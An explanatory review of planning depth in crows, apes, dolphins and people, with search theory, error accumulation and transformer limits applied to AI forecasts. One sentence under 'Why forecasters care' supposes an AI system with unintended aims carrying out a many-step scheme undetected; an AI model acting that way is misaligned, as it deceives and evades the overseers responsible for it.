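# How many steps ahead animals, people and machines can plan, and what that means for AI forecasts

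## What it means to plan several steps ahead

*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and picking the one with the highest expected value. Psychologists study planning in people, and biologists look for it in apes and birds. Computer scientists write programs that plan, and lately they have also looked for planning inside programs not designed to do it. How many steps ahead a planner can see also matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), because much of what people hope or fear from AI would take a long series of steps, each depending on the one before.

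The New Caledonian crow, from an island in the Pacific, uses stick tools in the wild. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) gave captured birds a problem that took three actions: pick up a short stick, use it to pull a stone out of a tube, and drop the stone into a box. The stone makes a platform in the box collapse, and the crow gets a piece of meat. Biologists call this metatool use, the use of one tool to obtain or make another.

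The stick moves the stone, the stone moves the platform, and the platform drops the meat. This is a causal chain, a series of events in which each brings about the next. The chain exists in the apparatus whether or not the crow has any idea of it. There are at least four possibilities for what the crow has in mind as it reaches for the stick.

### Four explanations of the same three actions

One is instinct. Animals inherit whole series of movements that look purposeful. A greylag goose that has started to roll a stray egg back to its nest will finish the movement even if someone takes the egg away. Some of what the crow does with the stick could be instinctive, since its species evolved using sticks. Its use of the stone is harder to explain this way, because these crows do not use stones in the wild and the experimenters had to train them to. Instinct also works together with learning.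 *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which inherited dispositions make an animal more likely to try certain behaviours in certain situations, and the animal then learns from what it tries.

Associative chaining is the explanation that sceptics about animal planning usually prefer. It is a learned sequence in which each result triggers the next action, with no picture of the goal. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, write out a chimpanzee's nut-cracking as an alternation of what the animal perceives and what it does, and the crow's performance fits the same notation:

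stick → *pick up* → stick in beak → *pull out stone* → stone in beak → *drop in box* → meat → *eat*

An animal can learn such a sequence from the end backwards. Suppose the crow already knows that dropping a stone into the box brings meat. Stones then become rewarding in themselves, much as a click becomes rewarding to a dog that has often heard it just before getting food. Because getting a stone is now rewarding, the crow learns to pull stones out with sticks, and then sticks become rewarding too.

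Enquist and his co-authors put this into an equation. After each experience the learned value *w* of a situation S changes by

Δ*w*(S) = α × [*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *w*(S)]

where S′ is the situation that came next, *u* is the inborn value of a situation (high for eating, slightly negative for waiting or working), and α sets the speed of learning. Say the meat is worth 10, the trial ends there, and the stage of holding a stone costs 1 in time and effort. With enough practice, "stone in beak" settles at 10 and "stick in beak" at −1 + 10 = 9. The value of the meat has travelled back to the first action, and the crow never had to think of meat while it reached for the stick. Enquist and colleagues believe that learning of this sort, helped by inherited dispositions, may be enough to account for efficient behaviour in most animals other than humans, and perhaps in all of them.

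The two remaining explanations do involve planning. In online planning, the crow chooses each move as it goes. Alex Taylor, who worked on the crow study, describes this in a ScienceAlert article as making one move, assessing its effects and then planning the next. In preplanning, the crow decides the whole sequence before its first move, so it already has the stone and the meat in mind when it picks up the stick.

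Luck can produce the behaviour too. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) point out in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* that an animal that cannot reach the food may start poking about at random and happen to pull out the second tool.

The crow would perform the same three actions under every explanation, but it would foresee nothing under instinct or chaining, perhaps one result at a time under online planning, and all three results in advance under preplanning. The number of actions an animal performs therefore doesn't show how many steps ahead it planned. An experimenter has to change the situation to tell the explanations apart. If the meat is missing, for instance, a planner should leave the stone alone, while an animal that is only chaining will keep fetching stones until they lose their learned value. Biologists still disagree about what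 such tests show. Lind and Jon-And think associative models predict animal behavior better than models borrowed from human thought do. *Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck* (2025), a reply to another article by the same pair, calls the evidence for mental simulation in mammals and birds overwhelming.

### Habit, planning and what lies between

Psychologists and computer scientists make a similar distinction between habitual and model-based choice. A habitual (or model-free) chooser relies on how well each action has worked in the past. This is fast, but it gives no guidance in a situation the chooser has never faced. A model-based chooser uses an internal model of how the world works to predict what each action would lead to. This is slow and takes effort, but it can find a good action in a new situation, such as another way to get dinner when the cooker breaks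 down.

People and machines can also mix the two, and the mixture gives planning depth an exact meaning. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, describe a chooser that simulates the first *k* steps and relies on habit for the rest. For *k* = 3 the value of an action is

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³ × (habitual value of carrying on from there)

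where *r*₀, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards it foresees at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At *k* = 0 the chooser is a pure creature of habit. As *k* grows it approaches a pure planner. A crow with *k* = 2 would foresee that the stick will get it a stone, and would then simply trust that stones are good to have. That bird is neither a mere chainer nor a full planner, and an experiment that allows for only those two possibilities will put it in the wrong box.

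### Depth, length, delay and task time

Outside the laboratory, people use "thinking ahead" for several quantities that have little to do with one another. Take a dinner. At nine on Friday evening a cook puts dried beans in water, because friends are coming for stew at seven on Saturday. The cook soaks a double portion, so that there will be some left for lunch on Monday. Before touching the beans, the cook has thought through four actions: soak tonight, shop in the morning, simmer in the afternoon, chill the leftovers. Everything else (finding the big pot, peeling, tasting, more salt) gets done as it comes up. Here are some plausible figures for this one stew:

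| Measure | What it counts | The stew |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Events, each of which brings about the next | 3: the beans soften, the soft beans cook through, the guests eat |
| Planning depth | Successive actions whose results the planner works out before taking the first one | 4 actions |
| Plan length | All the actions in the whole course of behaviour, foreseen or not | About 60 actions |
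| Planning horizon | How far ahead the planner takes consequences into account, in steps or in time | 63 hours, to Monday noon |
| Delay | Time between an action and the result it is for | 22 hours, from soaking to dinner |
| Task time | Working time a skilled person needs | 90 minutes |

Any one of these can change while the others stay the same. A cook who makes the same stew every Saturday may have a planning depth close to zero and still take the same sixty actions and ninety minutes. Using tinned beans would remove most of the delay but barely change the rest. When a squirrel buries a nut in October and eats it in February, the delay is four months, but that alone is no evidence that the squirrel foresaw the winter. A chess player may look five moves ahead and see the result within a minute. The planning horizon needs particular care because some researchers measure it in steps, which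 often makes it the same as depth, while others measure it in hours or years.

The number of steps also depends on how finely someone divides the activity. "Shop in the morning" is one action in the cook's plan, but perhaps thirty if we count smaller actions such as finding the keys, locking the door and crossing the road. The crow's three actions would be six or seven if an observer listed every hop between tube and box. Planning depths from different studies are comparable only if the steps are of similar size, and they often are not.

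The last row of the table gives the 50% time horizon, the measure that dominates recent discussion of AI. It describes an AI system by the length of task, in human expert working time, at which the system is predicted to succeed half the time. The definition comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives figures based mostly on software tasks. A kitchen robot with a 50% time horizon of ninety minutes would succeed at about half of all dinners as demanding as this one, whether it took ten minutes or a whole day over them. The figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, though it is easily mistaken for how long the machine keeps working.

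Repeating a task does not make it longer by METR's measure. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is one that nobody can easily split up, such as hunting for faults in a complicated program where each repair exposes a new problem. Even then, the number of hours does not show how many steps ahead anyone planned, because the expert whose time set the standard may have planned the whole job before starting or worked it out along the way.

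### The machines in question

Most of the AI systems in later sections are neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple connected units, loosely inspired by brain cells. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections, called weights, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer wrote (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It produces its answers one word or part of a word at a time.

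For each piece of text it produces, a language model runs information once through its layers, from input to output. This is called a forward pass. Any reasoning within a forward pass isn't written down, and researchers call it latent reasoning. A model can also write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, which is called its chain of thought. After writing "the stick reaches the stone", the model can read that line back and continue from it, so a problem too long for one forward pass may be manageable over several hundred.

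An agent is an AI model that acts repeatedly through tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and receives the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ability to act directly on its surroundings as the important difference between an agent and earlier text-producing models.

The puzzle about the crow also applies to each of these. A language model that produces a correct ten-step solution may have planned it in advance, worked out each step as it reached it, or learned the whole pattern from similar texts in training. An agent that takes five hundred actions to repair a program has a plan length of five hundred, but its planning depth could be only one.

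### Why forecasters care

Most of the things that would make AI very useful or very dangerous involve long chains of steps. In research, the design of the fifth experiment depends on the result of the fourth. A business pays for premises and stock months before it sells anything. An AI system with aims its developers never intended would have to carry out a scheme of many steps without being detected at any of them. A system that cannot carry out long chains of steps is limited in all of this work, however much it knows and however fast it runs.

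It is less obvious which quantity in the table is the limiting one. An agent with little planning depth might still finish a long project if it can check each result and adjust, just as a crow that plans as it acts may still get its meat. Shallow planning should hurt most when a bad first move can't be undone, or when intermediate results don't show whether the work is going well.

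## Why long chains are hard in theory, and what makes them easier

Longer plans are harder for two reasons. Each added step multiplies the number of sequences the planner has to choose among, and it adds another chance of a mistake when the planner carries out the plan.

### Too many sequences

If a planner has *b* options at every step and looks *d* steps ahead, there are *bᵈ* possible sequences. An animal that can move north, east, south or west on a grid has four options at each step, so it faces 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences when looking eight steps ahead and about 268 million when looking fourteen steps ahead. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only about five steps further in the same time, because 4⁵ is 1,024.

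However, a planner seldom has to compare every sequence. On an open grid, the 65,536 eight-step routes end on only 81 squares, so a planner can keep the best route it has found to each square and forget the rest. Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* describes a simple search procedure whose running time grows exponentially with a problem's "width", roughly the number of facts the planner has to keep track of together. Many standard test problems for planning programs have a small width when the goal is a single fact, such as a particular box being in a particular room. The plan for such a goal may be long, but it isn't hard to find.

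A large number of combinations also doesn't prove that there is no shortcut. In a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, the solver looks for true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of simple conditions, and there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. A well-known conjecture from 1999 was that every method needs time that grows at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ, for some constant *c* above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the conjecture is false. The new method is still very slow on large puzzles, but the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than *n*.

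Subgoals can cut the search. Suppose the animal knows that after four steps it has to pass through the only gate in a wall. It can search for a way to the gate (4⁴ = 256 sequences) and then for a way on from the gate (another 256), for a total of 512 sequences instead of 65,536. With a known waypoint after every second step, the total falls to 64. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* shows that planning at several levels of detail can turn an exponential search into one that grows only in proportion to the length of the plan, although, according to the paper, the assumptions behind this result would be difficult to guarantee in general.

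The hard part is knowing where the gate is. An animal that had to try 512 sequences for each of 128 possible midpoints would be back to 65,536 sequences. Subgoals can also interfere with each other. Korf (1985) gives the example of a small Rubik's Cube, where every known method has to undo parts it has already solved.

Korf proposed that programs learn macro-operators, fixed series of moves that they can then use as single moves. Stored routines can shorten a search. If the animal on the grid also knows four routines of four steps each, it has eight options, and any two routines take it eight steps, so it has only 8² = 64 sequences of two choices to consider. But if none of the routines fits the problem, they make the search longer, since eight decisions with eight options each give nearly 17 million sequences. A sequence that an animal has learned by associative chaining could serve as one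 of these routines, so an animal that chains may also plan, with whole chains as its steps.

A planner can also prune, which means dropping some options without exploring them. If our animal never considers the two directions that lead away from the food, it has 2⁸ = 256 sequences left, but it will miss every route that begins with a detour. (Psychologists have tested whether people do this too, in experiments described later.) Or the planner can stop early and use learned values to estimate what follows, like the chooser in the last section that simulates *k* steps and leaves the rest to habit. With *k* = 3, only 64 sequences remain. But the planner has to do much of the work beforehand, by learning those values from experience, and wrong values will mislead it.

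### Errors that pile up

A good plan is no use to someone who can't carry it out. The cook in the last section took about sixty actions to make a stew. If the cook gets each action right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the stew, the chance of a good stew is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

In general, a sequence of *n* steps with per-step reliability *p* succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Doubling the length squares the probability, so a planner that succeeds half the time at one length will succeed a quarter of the time at twice that length. To find the length that someone can complete with a chosen probability *s*, set *pⁿ* = *s* and take logarithms:

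*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Per-step reliability | Steps completed with 50% probability | With 80% | With 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the manageable chain ten times as long, though the improvement looks tiny and might go unnoticed on a test of single steps. The table also shows how much the manageable length depends on the success rate required for the whole chain. A machine that completes 693 steps half the time can be trusted with only ten if it may fail just once in a hundred attempts.

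Repairing a mistake before it does harm has the same effect as not making it. If a worker with *p* = 0.99 repairs 90% of errors in time, only one step in a thousand still goes wrong. This raises the effective reliability to 0.999 and the 50% length from 69 steps to 693.

How soon the checks come also matters. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps at *p* = 0.99, and the worker starts again whenever a perfect test at the end finds a mistake. Getting one good result would take about 23 million steps on average. If the same test came after every ten steps, and the worker had to redo only the last ten, the average would be about 1,106. Like the gate in search, checkpoints turn one long problem into many short ones. They require a test that can recognise a mistake and a way to go back, which isn't possible for some mistakes, such as burning onions.

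All these figures assume that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent, and that a single uncaught error makes the whole task fail. Real tasks break each of these assumptions. One step with a 50% chance of success lowers the overall chance as much as 69 steps at 99%, so a chain may get only as far as its first very hard step. Many errors are also harmless or easy to fix. A cook who forgets the salt, for example, can add it at the table. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that older AI agents tended to repeat an action that had failed, while newer ones were markedly better at adapting after a mistake.

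Errors also come in clusters. Someone who misreads the recipe will make several mistakes as a result. Clustering concentrates errors in fewer attempts, so for the same average reliability, more attempts are free of error than *pⁿ* predicts. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of cases in which METR ran one AI agent several times on the same task. In 83% of these cases, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

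Differences between tasks can also make an agent seem, from its overall success rates, to get more reliable as it goes along, even if its error rate within each task never changes. Suppose half of all tasks have steps with *p* = 0.999 and the other half have steps with *p* = 0.97. At 50 steps the overall success rate is 58%. Squaring that predicts 34% for 100 steps, but the true figure is 48%, because by then nearly all the successes come from the easy tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate per unit of task length, and in 2026 he concluded that the rate declines during a task. Zhao objects that curves of overall success rates can't show which is true.

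Zhao's own experiments suggest that the error rate can instead rise as tasks get longer. He gave two openly available reasoning models the same opening steps, either in a short task or at the start of one twice as long. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps in the longer task. The largest part of the drop seems to come from the longer lists of items in that task's instructions. If this holds more widely, multiplying out reliability measured on short tasks will overestimate reliability on long ones.

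### Steps that have to wait for each other

A thousand computers can divide 65,536 sequences among themselves, but they can't speed up a chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. This is a particular problem for language models, because nearly all of them are transformers, a type of neural network that can do many calculations at once but far fewer one after another.

A transformer turns each piece of text (a token) into a list of numbers and passes all the lists through a fixed stack of layers. Within a layer, attention lets each list draw on information from other lists, and then a small calculation updates each list separately. Each layer can use only what the layer before it produced. A longer input gives each layer more lists to process but doesn't add layers. In one pass through the stack (a forward pass), information therefore goes through as many rounds of processing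 as there are layers, whether the input is ten words or ten thousand.

Theorists make this exact by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) collects the main theorems. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores its numbers with about log *n* bits of precision for an input of length *n*, one forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. If the precision is also fixed, a pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class defined the same way but without majority gates.

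Writing out steps lifts this limit, because every token the model reads back gets its own pass through all the layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that with *T* written steps a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can. In effect, it can write down the value of one gate at a time and look back at earlier values as needed.

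The număr of steps a transformer writes out greatly affects which problems it can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that, for an input of length *n*, about log *n* written steps add very little. About *n* steps are enough to simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of which of a limited number of states it is in. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proofs of what transformers can do with written steps use a slightly modified transformer.

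A finite-state machine can keep track of five cups as someone repeatedly rearranges them. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a mathematical version in which the cups can end up in 60 different orders. Models that wrote down the order after every rearrangement were always right, even after 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced those notes with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing among 60 answers would give. Models that recorded the order only after every second rearrangement, or less often, also did no better than chance.

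Other models had to answer without notes, and their number of layers limited how many rearrangements they could follow. Models with two layers could follow about 8, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. They could follow more rearrangements than they had layers, presumably because a transformer can combine the first rearrangement with the second while it combines the third with the fourth. A model's layer count is therefore not a measure of its planning depth. A model can also gain serial steps without writing words, by feeding its internal numbers back into itself, provided that the number of rounds grows with the problem.

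Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) describes a much more modest goal, proving strong lower bounds for threshold circuits only two layers deep, as a major open problem. So it is still a conjecture, though one most theorists believe, that a model with log *n* bits of precision cannot follow the cups through arbitrarily many rearrangements in a single pass. This has been proved for models with fixed precision. In either case, the limit concerns inputs that grow while the model stays the same size, so it does not give a number of steps for any particular model.

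Training may also fail to produce a transformer that can compute everything it could with ideal weights. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories of single-pass transformers with how real ones behaved. Predictions that a task would be hard came true much more often than predictions that it would be easy, and no theory accounted for all the results. A prediction could also be correct for the wrong reason. As several theories predicted, small transformers failed to learn whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, but they also couldn't fit their training examples, which suggests that the difficulty lay in training rather than in what the network can represent.

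Writing out the steps also reintroduces the problem of accumulating errors, since each written step can be wrong. When He and colleagues gave the rearrangement problem in words to Qwen3-32B, a much larger open-weight model, it correctly answered 62% of problems with four rearrangements. At the same error rate per rearrangement, it would have solved 38% of problems with eight, but it solved 29%.

### When looking further ahead pays

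Even a planner capable of deep search may gain nothing from it. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated a prey animal trying to cross a 15-by-15 grid to safety while a predator hunts it. The predator is on average one and a half times as fast as the prey, and it chases the prey three quarters of the time and otherwise moves at random.

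One version of the prey plans before each step by imagining its possible moves and the predator's responses, up to a fixed limit of between 1 and 5,000 imagined situations. The other version acts from habit. It picks a complete route from those that earlier brought the best planner to safety, and follows it whatever the predator does.

With four directions to choose from at each move, prey that searches 5,000 situations can look only about six moves ahead, and safety is at least fourteen moves away. It can still get there because it replans after every move. A perfect search of all fourteen moves might not have helped much more, because predictions, like success, become less likely to hold as the chain gets longer. Each of the predator's moves has a 0.75 chance of being deliberate pursuit, so the chance that the next six all will be is 0.75⁶, or 18%, and for fourteen moves it is 2%.

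In the first set of simulations, meant to resemble open water, the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. The further it could see, the more its survival improved with extra planning. But prey that acted on habit did about as well as the best planner at every visual range. The routes that worked were nearly all alike, mostly along the edges of the grid, so an animal could memorise one.

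Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles, as on land, and let the prey see as far as the obstacles allowed. Where there were few obstacles, or very many, habit again did as well as planning. Planning helped most in between, where open patches alternated with cover as on a savanna, and habit did much worse there. The planning prey hid behind obstacles and lured the predator out of the way, and when to do this depended on where the predator was. When the planning prey could see only five squares or fewer on this terrain, it lost its advantage over a habitual prey with full sight.

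Even there, prey did not need to plan all the time. A third kind followed habit in poorly connected parts of the grid, such as corners and corridors, and planned only when entering or crossing squares with many onward routes. It survived about as often as the prey that planned at every move.

Mugan and MacIver connect these results to vertebrates' move onto land, which began about 380 million years ago. An animal can see roughly a hundred times as far on land as in water. *A short natural history of mental time travels* retells their argument, explaining that a fish mostly sees things already within striking range, so it needs quick reflexes more than foresight. The simulations show that planning could have helped animals on land, but they gave the prey a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. A real animal would have to learn both. Good eyesight on land can't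 be enough by itself, because many reptiles have it and there is less evidence of planning in reptiles than in mammals and birds. Mugan and MacIver suggest this may be because the computation needed for search grows exponentially with every step ahead and may require a larger or faster brain.

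## Laboratory experiments with apes and birds

Most laboratory tests of planning in animals measure either how many actions an animal will string together to get food or how long it will keep a tool before it can use it. A raven that keeps a stone for 17 hours and then drops it into a box needs only two actions, taking the stone and using it, while an ape may use five sticks in sequence within a few minutes.

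### Using tools to get tools

Wimpenny and colleagues tested whether captive New Caledonian crows could use three tools in a row. They put food deep inside a clear tube and left a short stick on the table. Four longer sticks lay in other tubes, too deep for a crow's beak to reach. In the hardest version, the crow had to use the short stick to get a medium one, the medium one to get the longest, and the longest to get the food. The crow had its back to the food while fetching the sticks.

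Three of the six crows had practised pulling sticks out of tubes with their beaks. All three used one stick to get another on the first trial that required it. Betty got the food every time, including in all three of her three-stick trials. Pierre twice failed to get the stick he needed, left the room, and came back with a twig long enough to skip a step. The three crows without this practice at first got no food when they needed more than one stick. Barry worked out what to do during his 22nd trial. Kenny had 77 extra trials and never used a stick to fetch another stick.

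The difference suggests that the practised birds were combining steps they already knew. Pigeons can do this, as a 1984 experiment described by Wimpenny and colleagues showed. Robert Epstein and his co-workers taught pigeons to push a box towards a green spot and, in separate sessions, to climb onto a fixed box and peck at something that looked like a banana. When the pigeons later found the box some way from the banana, with no green spot, they pushed it underneath, climbed up and pecked. Pigeons that had learned only one of the two skills never solved the problem.

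Wimpenny and colleagues therefore built a second apparatus, from which none of their birds had taken a tool. Corbeau, a crow new to the experiment, fetched one stick with another on his first trial. He, Pierre and a third crow, Uék, solved the three-stick problem at least some of the time, and they got better at it. Corbeau's success rate rose from 30% to 69%, and Pierre's from 70% to 100%.

It is less clear what the crows foresaw. They went for a stick before trying for the food more often when the food was further in, so they took some account of distance. But they often fetched a stick that was too short, and only Uék ever completed a three-stick trial without an error. When there was no food, all three birds still poked a fetched stick into the empty frame at least once. Uék often carried her sticks off to other parts of the aviary, as if she valued the sticks themselves, which associative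 chaining predicts. Wimpenny and colleagues found no firm evidence of human-like planning, though they thought Corbeau's first trial left the possibility open.

Apes have managed longer sequences. In *Sequential Tool Use in Great Apes*, Martin-Ordas, Schumacher and Call (2012) gave eight chimpanzees, four orangutans and three bonobos at Leipzig Zoo the crows' problem, then a longer version in which the ape started with a 20-centimetre stick. Sticks of 25, 35, 45 and 55 centimetres lay on a platform, each further back than the last, so that each stick was just long enough to fetch the next. When a slice of banana lay 50 centimetres away, the ape needed all five sticks to get it.

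Twelve of the 15 apes managed this at least once, four of them on their first attempt. Fifi, a chimpanzee, succeeded in all nine trials, and the other 11 succeeded in between 22% and 89% of theirs. Martin-Ordas and colleagues had not trained the apes on the separate steps, as other experimenters often do, but three of the four that succeeded on their first attempt had already been tested on the three-stick version.

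So the plan length was at least five tool uses, but the planning depth could have been one. Only one new stick was within reach at any moment, so an ape could get the longest by following the rule "if this stick won't reach the banana, use it to get a longer one". Martin-Ordas and colleagues rejected a similar rule because, when the apes needed the 45-centimetre stick to reach the banana, they tended to fetch it first instead of trying with the 35-centimetre one, though statistically no stick clearly stood out. But an ape that can see that a stick is too short would do the same without having worked out the rest of the sequence.

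The apes' behaviour on trials without food is mixed evidence of planning. They still fetched sticks in 54% of those trials, compared with 80% when they needed one extra stick to get the banana. But they almost never poked at the empty platform, while the crows did so more readily. Martin-Ordas and colleagues take this as a sign that the apes had the food in mind.

Bernhard Rensch and Jürgen Döhl gave a chimpanzee named Julia a harder problem in the 1960s. According to Martin-Ordas and colleagues, Julia faced up to five locked, transparent boxes at once. She had to look at one box to see what kind of key would open it, find that key inside another locked box, see what kind of key that box needed, and so on. An animal that starts from the food and traces the keys back to the first box is looking several steps ahead. But it only needs to do this if it can choose where to begin, because an animal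 with a single key can just open whatever it fits. Julia also had several rounds of training beforehand, and Martin-Ordas and colleagues doubt that anyone can say whether she would have succeeded without it.

Tecwyn, Thorpe and Chappell (2013), in *A novel test of planning ability*, tested apes without using tools. They gave orangutans and bonobos a box in which the animals had to rotate a series of paddles to bring a reward to the right place. They concluded that the apes could plan one step at a time as they acted (online planning) but could not plan before they began (preplanning).

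### Hiding the next step

The stick, stone and meat problem comes from a series of experiments in which Gruber and colleagues tried to isolate preplanning. They put the stages in different compartments of a wooden screen so that the crow could never see more than one at a time. The crow had a minute to look around. An experimenter then put out the first tool, and the crow picked it up within 15 seconds.

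Each problem also included an object the crow had to ignore. The stick version added a second tube with another stick in it to the problem already described. The stone version reversed the order, so the crow had to use a stone to release a long stick and then use the stick to get meat out of a tube. Here the object to ignore was a second stone. The experimenter stopped the trial after any wrong choice, and a crow passed if it got 16 out of 20 trials right.

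Before the main tests, the crows learned to choose the right tool for an apparatus they couldn't see. They averaged eight errors when the two tools lay side by side, but 30.7 when the tools were in separate compartments. Gruber and colleagues think the crows would probably have failed the tests without this training.

| Test | What was new about it | Crows that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Stick version | The crow has to fetch a stone and ignore a stick | 11 of 14 |
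| Stone version | The crow has to fetch a stick and ignore a stone | 4 of 14 |
| Both versions mixed with a shortcut | In some trials the first tool can get the meat directly, so the crow should ignore the others | 4 of 8 |
| Same tool in two kinds of apparatus, starting with a stick | The crow has to remember the apparatus instead of the tool inside it | 3 of 3 |
| Same tool in two kinds of apparatus, starting with a stone | As above, with the tools reversed | 1 of 3 |

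Gruber and colleagues still had to deal with online planning. In the first year of the study, a crow could carry its tool to a compartment, look, and go elsewhere without penalty. When they reanalysed the results for that year's successful birds without the trials in which this happened, two crows still did better than chance on the stick version. Aretha got 12 out of 14 correct and Freddie got 14 out of 18. In the second year, the experimenters counted looking without touching as an error. Two crows still did well on the stick version, Triton with 16 out of 20 and Saturn with 20 out of 20. Gruber and colleagues call the results conclusive evidence that some of these crows can preplan.

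In the stick version, the crow's first choice really does depend on something further ahead. Nothing about the two tubes shows which one to go to. The stone is the right thing to fetch only because the meat is in a box that takes stones, and that box is out of sight. A crow that works this out has looked two tool uses ahead. (By the finer count used earlier, which includes picking up the stick, it is three actions.)

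Still, there are easier ways to pass some of the tests. A crow that liked stones better than sticks would get a perfect score on the stick version and do badly on the stone version. The group did much better on the stick version. Gruber and colleagues offer other explanations, such as that the birds found a stone more awkward to hold. In the last pair of tests, a crow holding a stick had to take it to a tube rather than a platform box. All the birds had already learned that sticks go with tubes, so they only needed to remember where the tube was.

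The four crows that passed the mixed test can't have done so just by preferring stones, because the right choice was sometimes a stone, sometimes a stick and sometimes neither. This makes it the most convincing of the tests. However, the crows took 25 to 69 trials to pass and got meat every time they were right, so they had some opportunity to learn rules for the different situations. Saturn, which had a perfect score on the stick version, failed the mixed test.

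Two dolphins at a Florida aquarium solved some problems but then failed one that looks no harder. Kuczaj, Xitco and Gory (2010), in *Can Dolphins Plan their Behavior?*, taught them to get a fish by dropping four weights into a container. The dolphins learned this from human divers, who always carried one weight at a time. When the experimenters moved the weights further away, both dolphins began to carry several at once. In another task, a single weight could open three boxes, but the dolphins could not get it back from one of them. Both soon learned to leave that box until last.

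In *Instinct vs. Insight*, Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley describe another test of the same dolphins, Bob and Toby. The dolphins had to drop a weight into the box and then poke a stick into it within about 15 seconds, before a door closed. They learned this easily. When the experimenters put the stick more than 80 feet away, the dolphins kept dropping the weight first and racing off for the stick, and the door kept closing before they got back. They never tried fetching the stick first, and eventually gave up.

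The solution takes no more actions than before, but the dolphins would have had to fetch the stick before they could use it, and they had always fetched it after dropping the weight. Their failure is what we would expect if dropping the weight had become their cue to get the stick. Kuczaj and colleagues conclude from the weight tasks that dolphins have a fairly general and flexible ability to plan. But Suddendorf and colleagues think the dolphins' foresight is quite restricted, and point out that they often collected two, three or five weights when they needed four.

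### Keeping a tool for later

The best-known experiments on delay are in Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call's *Apes save tools for future use* (2006) and Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath's *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017). Lind's *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) discusses both in detail.

Mulcahy and Call taught orangutans and bonobos to get a reward with a tube or a hook. They then blocked access to the reward and let the ape choose between the useful tool and three useless objects. The ape went to a waiting room and could return an hour later to use the tool if it had taken it along. In one series of trials the wait was 14 hours. Kabadayi and Osvath taught ravens to drop a stone into an apparatus and to trade a bottle cap to a human for food. The ravens had to choose one of these objects 15 minutes or 17 hours before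 they could use it. The apes and ravens both chose the useful object more often than chance would predict.

These are long planning horizons if the animals had the later reward in mind, but the sequence is very short, and the animal has to make only one correct choice. It may have made that choice without considering the future. Training had linked the tube, the hook, the stone and the bottle cap with food, but not the other objects, so an animal that takes whatever it has come to like best will choose correctly. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf raised this kind of objection to the raven study in 2017.

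Lind put the objection to work in a computer model. It contains the learning rule described earlier, in which the value of meat travels back to a stick, and it adds a rule for making choices. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *eᵛ*, where *v* is the learned value of choosing it. Suppose a raven has learned a value of 5 for taking the stone, 2 for taking a small treat and 1 for taking each of three useless objects. The probability that it takes the stone is

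*e*⁵ / (*e*⁵ + *e*² + 3*e*¹) = 148.4 / 164.0, or about 91%

The simulated raven nearly always passes up a treat it could eat now for a stone it can't use until later. This choice looks like self-control, even though nothing in the model represents the future.

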